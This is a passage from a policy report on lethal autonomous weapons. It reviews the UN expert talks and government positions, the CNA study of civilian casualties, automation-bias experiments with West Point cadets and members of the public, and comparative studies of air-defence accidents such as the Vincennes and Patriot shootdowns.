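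The case for a ban also draws on expert consultation. The governmental experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and the ICRC, academics and campaigners contributed, according to the experts' chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting. Such consultation helps identify safeguards that specialists from rival countries consider workable, but it does not produce evidence of how often those safeguards fail.

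### What governments put forward

Austria, which wants binding rules, told the same meeting that technology was advancing too fast for more delay and that countries would otherwise each interpret the law in their own way. It mentioned no attack. Russia's delegate also mentioned none, and said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm, but gave no figures. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Russia could then describe its drone tests in Zaporizhzhia as controlled, because people had chosen the petrol station.

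Turkey was more specific in another United Nations transcript, from 4 September, in which its delegate recorded several reservations before the experts adopted their report. Turkey did not accept that the text created new obligations, that "control" meant constant direct human control, or that anyone would have to share source code or training data. Source code and training data would be among the first things an outside investigator wanted to see after a disputed strike. The government has commercial as well as legal reasons for its reservations, because a Turkish state-owned company makes the Kargu-2.

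The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomous weapons technology has humanitarian benefits. The paper listed munitions that deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, and automated target identification. Some of these would be just as useful in a weapon that a person controls. In 2026 the United States focused on the wording of the rules. Human Rights Watch reported that states including Russia and the United States had demanded changes that removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text from all international law to the laws of war. According to WGCU, the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

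India has called a binding treaty premature. Israel, the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the five countries that voted against a UN resolution on the subject in October 2026. The American, Russian and Israeli armed forces presumably have records that would help test the claim that automation spares civilians, but their governments did not base their case mainly on such records.

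### Lessons from Afghanistan and Iraq

The best evidence on the sceptics' side comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. CNA (2018) examined the belief, common in Geneva, that civilians are safe if a person makes the final decision to fire. It drew on analyses of American operations since 2001, many by its own staff. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties.

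CNA illustrates the figures with six cases. In one, from May 2011, US soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week saw people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one of them apparently with a weapon slung over their back. The people were cutting grass with sickles. The commander approved an attack, which killed a girl and wounded four others aged 6 to 17.

In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the soldiers on the ground never learned this. They called in helicopters, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

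The study also describes how a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in April 2003. An early-warning aircraft was reporting the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own track and classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. CNA found that the operator had not been monitoring the available information, which included the friendly identification. Automation bias is therefore a more likely explanation here than in the Tornado shootdown, although the operator never saw the friendly identification and so did not knowingly choose the system's classification over it.

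CNA found several earlier points at which people could have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. Planners had put Patriots in the area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Training had not emphasised checking the system's tracks against other information, and nobody told higher command before firing. CNA concluded that a rule about the decision to fire would not cover most of these opportunities.

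CNA found support for this in the reforms that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made from 2009. Commanders studied normal daily life in an area before an operation, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake farming for an ambush. They also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions did not appear to become less effective. CNA recommended that the Geneva talks concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks, and treat human control as something that people exercise throughout planning and targeting.

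### Could automation spare civilians?

An imperfect machine can still save lives if it makes fewer mistakes than people doing the same job. The soldiers in Kunar expected an attack and were afraid to wait. An uncrewed drone could wait longer, because no crew would die if it were destroyed. Software can also react to a supersonic missile when a crew would have almost no time to respond. If a weapon reliably kills fewer civilians than the alternative, a commander who refuses to use it is accepting avoidable deaths. CNA notes that the law might then require its use, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons.

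CNA also suggests using AI to predict the indirect effects of an attack. It cites a coalition airstrike on a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, that reportedly killed no civilians but cut the city's main water pipe and left an estimated 200,000 people without safe water. Software might have warned the planners, but it would have been a decision-support system, and the benefits of such a system don't justify letting a weapon choose its own targets.

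CNA's evidence shows that people often misidentify targets. It does not show that machines do so less often, and CNA does not claim that it does. A machine identified the target in only one of the six cases, and it was wrong. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks for autonomous and other weapons, which would require counting how many times each weapon was used as well as how many mistakes were made.

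The Uruzgan case also gives some support to the people CNA is arguing against. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. Hours of drone surveillance had failed to convey this sign of civilians to the soldiers who ordered the attack. The pilots stopped too late for many of the victims, but a weapon set to destroy three vehicles and their occupants might have carried on.

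The decline in civilian casualties in Afghanistan is encouraging but hard to interpret, because CNA gives no figures for it in this study and does not separate the effect of the reforms from other changes in the war. Its finding on drones suggests that better technology may not protect civilians by itself. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief in the drone's precision that led forces to use inadequate procedures. It cautioned that the result applied to that period and setting.

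### Why outcomes cannot replace responsibility

Supporters of a ban reply that a low error rate is not enough. The Stop Killer Robots coalition told the Geneva experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, had earlier asked whether the manufacturer or the programmer would answer for a war crime. The families of people killed by mistake can fairly ask who decided on the attack and why, and they cannot learn that from an average error rate.

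Human control does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. The Navy found nobody culpable for the 290 deaths on Flight 655, although people had made every important decision. CNA points out that the law generally limits war crimes to intentional acts or serious negligence, which excludes many honest mistakes. Investigators could question the Vincennes crew about their decisions, but if a weapon selects the target itself, they have to question the people who designed it, tested it and chose where to send it. Those people can still be responsible, but it is harder to establish what any of them should have foreseen.

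A standard based on mistaken attacks also leaves out the deaths that commanders accept in advance, such as those Israeli officers described in Gaza. It would be hard to enforce too, because the armed forces being judged would hold nearly all the data. A weapon's error rate will be known, if at all, only after people have died, whereas an inspector can check before a war whether it has a working abort function.

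CNA argues persuasively that control over the trigger is too narrow a test. It makes a much weaker case for dropping human control from the rules, and its own recommendations rely on human judgement throughout. The ICRC's advocacy paper disputes the claimed benefits by saying that the most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about marketing, but much like the claim it disputes, it does not separate the effect of the technology from the effects of where armies fight and how many civilian deaths they accept.

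### What the talks decided

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, combines the two approaches. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. It also asks states to ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, to test it realistically, to give operators understandable displays, and to reduce automation bias. The draft cites no accidents, but several of these measures would address failures that the Vincennes and Patriot inquiries found.

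Before the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, the Kargu-2 counts as autonomous even when a pilot is flying it. The British government had objected to a definition of this kind in 2024, but it warmly welcomed the experts' report. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have selected and a general class of objects. A weapon that searches for a class of objects and chooses its own target is autonomous, so a drone sent to find any propane tank would count.

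Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Other totals are higher because they measure weaker support. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites the campaign's figure of 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle. The UN resolution of 29 October received 163 votes.

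The convention works by consensus, so states could not decide the matter on these numbers. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two proposals under consideration before the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

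The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* stresses that nothing guarantees it will be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

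Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how countries were implementing the convention. Such a review would have been a natural occasion to ask about incidents.

### A duty to report incidents

The December 2025 draft proposed something close to a reporting duty. States would have to maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations of the laws of war. This would be useful but narrow, because an army could investigate itself and report to its own ministry. The clause does not require states to publish anything, or even to notify the victims' government.

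Because the duty covers only possible violations, it would exclude many of the most informative cases. A military that shoots down its own aircraft by mistake has not usually broken the laws of war, so the Tornado shootdown and the Gettysburg's shootdown of a Super Hornet would probably fall outside the duty. So would near misses and cases where an operator stopped a wrong attack in time. The clause also does not require states to record how often they used a weapon without trouble, so outsiders still could not calculate a failure rate.

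Whether the September report kept the incident-reporting clause is unclear. The chair described the agreed text as including measures on responsibility and accountability, and Human Rights Watch did not list the clause among the losses. Published accounts of the November conference do not mention an incident-reporting duty. Even if the clause remains, the removal of traceability would weaken it, because investigators need a record of what the weapon detected and when it attacked. Without a binding instrument, any such clause is only a proposal, and Turkey has already stated on record that the agreed text creates no new obligations.

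In 2018 CNA suggested, though not as a treaty rule, that armed forces routinely analyse their operational data and compare civilian casualty rates between weapons, as analysts had done for drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan. If governments shared even part of that analysis, the experts in Geneva would have better evidence to discuss than competing predictions.

### Incentives and access

| | ICRC | Campaign and monitoring groups | Governments |
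|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Wants a treaty, but depends on warring parties for access | Want to limit civilian harm, and benefit from striking cases | Want to protect their forces, weapons and reputations, or to restrain rivals |
| Access to victims | Direct contact in many wars | Interviews after some attacks | Good for their own casualties, often poor for foreign civilians |
| Access to classified records | Limited to what parties share in confidence | Mostly leaks | Extensive for their own forces |
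| Publication of methods | Publishes its legal reasoning, but keeps much of its dialogue with armed forces private | Varies: AOAV publishes its counting method | Seldom publish the data behind their claims |

The ICRC may know more about particular attacks than its papers reveal. It raises suspected violations privately with the parties to a conflict, because accusing them publicly could make it lose access to prisoners and the wounded. The lack of named incidents in its submissions is therefore only weak evidence that it knows of none, but readers cannot count cases they have not seen as evidence.

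Campaigners have less reason to hold back and more reason to overstate, as Stop Killer Robots did about the Kargu-2 in Libya. The coalition's tallies of government positions are easier to trust, because diplomats state those positions in public and would object to errors.

A government's position does not always follow its military interests. France and Germany both have large arms industries, but WGCU lists them among the countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules. CNA's study deserves some extra weight because some of its findings embarrassed its sponsor's side, especially the poor record of American drones. But its conclusions suit a government that prefers flexible rules, and some of the underlying analyses came from within the military. Readers can follow the argument from the published cases, but they cannot recalculate the finding that misidentification caused about half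 of the casualties.

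## Experiments on people who supervise automated weapons

Accident investigators often struggle to tell whether a crew trusted a machine too much, because they seldom know what the crew would have decided without it. Experimenters can test for this by asking people for their own answer, then showing them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and counting how many change their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this method to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public.

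### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The cadets took part in May 2025. All were enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

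Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In five of the real rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, while the other five were harder because the picture hid one feature completely.

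After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a "team member", which the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The survey software randomized both descriptions and whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their original answer stood.

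Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the times a participant switched to match wrong advice from the AI. With only two possible answers, every such switch meant giving up a correct one. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. They counted it whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. Both counts cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

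| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| AI was right and the participant did not switch, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
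| Changed answer when the adviser was described as well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was described as still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The adjusted rates are more useful for judging supervision because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They are still fairly imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 15.0 to 21.3 for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets.

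Even the adjusted rates understate how often people gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, because in some rounds the participant and the AI were both wrong. If participants did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the public abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, and the cadets about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

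The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker than it looks. The researchers counted 229 rejections of good advice, and the AI was presumably right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. But the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, so they would already have had the correct answer in most of those 258 rounds. On those figures, the AI offered them a correction to reject only about 60 times. The way the researchers counted therefore probably explains why they found aversion equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

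Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. This overstates what the system did, because Aegis left the crew to identify the aircraft.

### Did training make the difference?

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, which may have made them more careful. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, which the public hardly did.

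Attention to these descriptions did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. In service, it would help only if the descriptions were true, which depends on someone having tested the weapon properly.

The study did not assign participants to receive training or go without it, so it cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets came from one country and answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become widely used. They were also much better at the task. The public's score of 52 per cent was barely above chance on a task with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as well tested. Some of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may therefore have been a sensible response to poor performance.

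The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and a measure of knowledge of and experience with AI, so skill alone is less likely to explain the cadets' result. But knowing more about AI did not predict fewer errors, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets. The reason could instead be military training in general, the sort of person who goes to West Point, or more effort on the survey. An academy could test whether AI instruction reduces errors by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class before the experiment and to the other half afterwards.

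Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". He also said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Both comments seem fair, although the study did not test the effect of training and only gives a reason to do so.

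### The nine-country survey

The public sample came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China, the survey covered only city dwellers. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice.

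Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with a little AI background switched their answers most often when given AI advice. They switched in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers attribute this to a little knowledge making people overconfident. They argue that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a bit trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

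The curve shows how often people changed their answers but does not separate good changes from bad ones, so a rise from 20 to 25 per cent could mean that people were accepting more useful corrections. Horowitz and Kahn give some evidence on this for participants who had done badly in practice. Those with little AI background corrected a mistake in about half of the relevant changes, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. The remaining changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This supports the claim that experts use advice better, at least in that group.

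The 2026 West Point study qualifies Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 work in two ways. First, the cadets identified aircraft very differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect such a difference. Second, AI background, which was central to the 2023 explanation, did not predict who would follow wrong advice. However, the West Point study tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could easily have missed a curved relationship.

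### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much higher rates of switching in two simulated drone-strike experiments. The first tested 135 university students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 Americans online.

Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. The robot said it could make mistakes but did not mention that its advice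 was random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. They almost never changed it when the robot agreed. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.

Those reversal rates include wrong answers that people were right to change, but the published totals allow an estimate of how often people reversed correct ones. If people's first answers were as accurate in disagreements as in the first experiment overall, then in every 100 disagreements about 72 first answers were right, people reversed 58 answers, and about 54 final answers were right. This means that people abandoned about 38 correct answers and fixed about 20 wrong ones, so they gave up roughly 53 per cent of their correct answers. The same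 calculation gives 70 per cent for the second experiment, but that estimate is less reliable because it also implies that people changed wrong answers less often than right ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

The robot's appearance had little effect on how persuasive it was. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen. In the second, people reversed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and 67.9 per cent of the time with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured. People were also less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so bad advice to fire may be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

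A difference in what people could check probably explains much of the gap between these results and the cadets'. The cadets could look at the wing tips again, at least in the easier rounds, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100. The two studies also differ in their participants and many other details, so this comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, an officer who sees a label and a set of coordinates is more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets.

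### Israeli personnel and a three-month exercise

The largest experiment with military participants suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when an attack threatened heavy harm to civilians, and it weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

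This evidence is important because the participants and the software were closer to real targeting than in the other experiments. The result and the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender could both be true, although they seem to conflict. A soldier in an experiment considers a limited number of cases and knows that researchers are interested in the answers, whereas an officer who approves dozens of names a day under pressure to produce targets may stop hesitating. Aversion is also a safeguard only when the recommendation is wrong. A soldier who rejects a correct warning that a building is a school makes the attack more dangerous.

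*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to advice from an adviser they know well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options. After their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

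The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are not errors. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds just because the researchers asked again. The comparison between advisers is more useful. After receiving advice, 49 per cent of the cadets advised by the robot changed their minds, as did 48 per cent of those advised by the human. Kahn and colleagues also found no significant difference among the West Point cadets, who switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice.

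Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to defer to advice from any source. This is consistent with the Vincennes incident, where the crew mostly accepted false reports from one another. Replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's might not make the person who approves an attack more careful.

### When the person makes the machine's mistakes

Adding a human reviewer sounds as if it should multiply the safety of a system. If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer 5 per cent, it is tempting to conclude that both will be wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time. That holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. The correct calculation is:

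P(wrong attack) = P(machine is wrong) × P(person approves, given that the machine is wrong)

The second probability can be far higher than the reviewer's ordinary error rate. Suppose software searches drone pictures for missile launchers and flags 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are farm lorries. An analyst checks every picture before an attack. In an earlier test with 1,000 pictures of lorries, she mistook 50 for launchers, so her commander expects her to let through about five of the software's 100 mistakes.

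But 40 of the lorries in her test had long loads under tarpaulins, and she got 36 of those wrong. The software also mistakes covered lorries for launchers, and they make up 80 of the 100 lorries it has wrongly flagged. At the same 90 per cent error rate, the analyst would approve 72 of these 80 and reject the remaining 28 of the 100. But she also sees that the software has marked every vehicle as a launcher. If she defers to it on a quarter of those 28, she approves another seven. She has then approved 79 lorries and stopped 21 mistakes instead of the expected 95.

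A second analyst looking at the same pictures would probably be fooled by the same tarpaulins. A radar that recognises 80 per cent of lorries, covered or not, would help much more. If the army attacked only when the analyst and the radar both indicated a launcher, about 16 lorries would be attacked. The radar misses 20 per cent of lorries, four times the analyst's rate in her test, but it is a better check on the software because its mistakes are different from the software's.

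The experiments with the cadets and with Holbrook's robot measure only the part of this problem that comes from people deferring to the machine. The researchers made the advice wrong at random, so it was as likely to be wrong about an easy picture as a hard one. Real software is more likely to fail on pictures that also confuse people, so the experiments may understate how many of a machine's mistakes a person would approve.

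Working with a machine may also make people's own mistakes more like the machine's. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 paper on a non-military classification task, reports that in one experiment, participants who had worked with a biased AI made no fewer errors after the researchers took it away, which suggests that they had learned its mistaken way of classifying. If analysts do the same, their independent judgement will become a weaker check on the software the longer they use it.

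### Possible remedies

To reduce over-reliance, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues did not test the measures on decisions to kill.

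The results give some reason for caution, because participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. Committing first may have helped a little, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much. A delay would be most useful if the supervisor could use it to look at new evidence, but it could be dangerous for a crew with only seconds to stop a missile.

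Information about a system's reliability has had modest effects. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Among the West Point cadets, the difference was about four points. Neither survey tested a confidence score that varied from one target to the next. Such a score, if accurate, would be more useful because it would help a supervisor decide which recommendations to doubt.

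Explanations reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments, but this does not show that they remedy automation bias. An explanation that persuades people to accept more correct recommendations may also persuade them to accept more wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Anyone testing explanations should report separately how often they led people to accept good and bad advice, because a rise in overall acceptance could be an improvement or a danger.

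### From a screen to combat

These experiments are good evidence that a machine's advice changes people's decisions. The researchers controlled when the machine was wrong and randomly assigned what each participant saw, so there is little doubt that bad advice caused many of the errors. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often a crew in combat will approve a mistaken recommendation.

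The advice in these studies was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a weapon with that record. Better software may not make supervision easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct warnings in a row may barely look at the next one, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce that experience.

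The experiments made people form their own opinion before they received any advice, which probably made them more independent than a real crew would be. A real console tends to show the machine's answer first. In 2003, for example, the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol without first being asked what they thought the object was.

Other differences between the experiments and combat could make people more or less likely to accept a system's recommendation. Danger may make a crew quicker to accept a warning, because ignoring a real missile could kill them. Responsibility for real deaths may make an officer more reluctant to approve an attack, as the Israeli results suggest. Participants in the aircraft survey could only answer "friendly" or "enemy", whereas a crew may be able to wait, query the aircraft again or call headquarters. The participants also had no commander demanding a decision and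 had not just worked a long watch.

None of the aircraft rounds tested what people do when a machine gives no advice, because participants who received none could not change their answer. Yet missing warnings are part of the problem in some of the most serious cases, possibly including the use of Maven before the strikes on Iran. To test this, an experiment would have to let people act without a prompt and measure whether they noticed a danger that the machine had missed.

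An armed force could get closer to real conditions by adding a few false tracks and threats that the system misses to long exercises with full crews. It could record whether operators noticed each error, how long they took and whether they could still stop the attack. It could also test a new display or training course by assigning some crews to it at random.

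## Comparative studies of accidents and their causes

Researchers who want to know why real crews fail have to rely on the few accidents that armed forces have described publicly. Most of these accidents had several causes, which are harder to separate than in an experiment that changes one factor at a time. Four groups of researchers have drawn general claims from largely the same cases, but they disagree about whether the main fault lies in accepted practice, crew training, software development or the habits of each military service.

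### Twenty-eight systems and four failures

In the broadest study, *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They then looked closely at how people worked with four systems that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. Their cases were the Vincennes, the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, flight 752, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in July 2014.

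Bode and Watts conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. In their view, human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over decades, people have also come to mean less by "control" as more tasks were handed to machines. Bode and Watts argue that this practice has led armed forces to treat a low standard of supervision as appropriate, a norm that no government announced. They fear that this norm will undermine the Geneva talks, presumably because states could promise human control and mean only the control that air-defence crews already have.

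If Bode and Watts are right, we should expect armed forces to respond to accidents with small adjustments and keep the automation. The Army's response to the 2003 shootdowns partly fits, since it changed its training and procedures but kept Patriot's automatic mode. But the Air Force greatly increased human control by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Flight 752 also fits poorly, because the Iranian operator fired without the approval he needed, which suggests too much human discretion. Bode and Watts published a month before Iran's final report on that case, so they had less information about it than later readers.

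Their detailed studies cover only systems that had failed. To show that automation caused the failures, they would need to compare these systems with equally automated ones that have never hit a friendly aircraft, and to know how often crews used each. An unspoken norm is also hard to test for, because an army may know that its supervision is inadequate and not want to pay for better.

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how a system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's output. They consider training necessary but "not a panacea". They also argue that control at the moment of use matters more than control at earlier stages, such as research and development.

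### Crews who trusted the machine

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the system's problems to its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a missile-defence system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army therefore told crews in its early guidance not to use the automatic mode.

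In 1991 Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step. The Army was convinced that it worked, then reduced its crews' experience and training. One general later described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing that year found officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied".

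On Hawley's account, mistakes should cluster among crews with short, repetitive training who face an unfamiliar situation while using a system that is usually right. He reports that such incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as expected.

Only half of this explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. An officer who meant only to get the launchers ready gave a "ready" order, which set off an automatic launch. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten what his order would do. Hawley says that radar interference had produced a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile's own seeker then found the jet. The officer's mistake had more to do with poor preparation than with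 trusting the machine's judgement. The trust explanation fits the Vincennes even less, because its crew disregarded correct data.

Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. He may be inclined to see the accidents as confirmation, and outsiders cannot easily check the original prediction because the paper was not published until 2005. He also thinks people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work. If he is right, longer courses would help only up to a point, which is close to what Bode and Watts say.

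### Decisions made in the design office

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the important mistakes are often made years before a crew sees the weapon. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials settle the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and users test it near the end, when redesigning it costs too much. As a result, users get confusing displays, developers miss hazards that a user would have spotted, and known faults remain.

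Ding's best story concerns the Vincennes. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not add this, so operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. But he told Ding this decades later, in 2023, and he acknowledged that his managers had sound objections, namely that the screen had little space, crews might have too much to read, and the radar's vertical beam width could distort the calculation.

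Ding also cites a GAO report on weapons testing, released three weeks after the shootdown. The auditors had finished their interviews by March 1988, so hindsight about Flight 655 could not have influenced the answers. They found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly where a test threat would come from, when, and what type it would be. The report is stronger evidence than a memory from the 1970s. It shows that the testing was weak, but does not prove that a better test would have changed the display.

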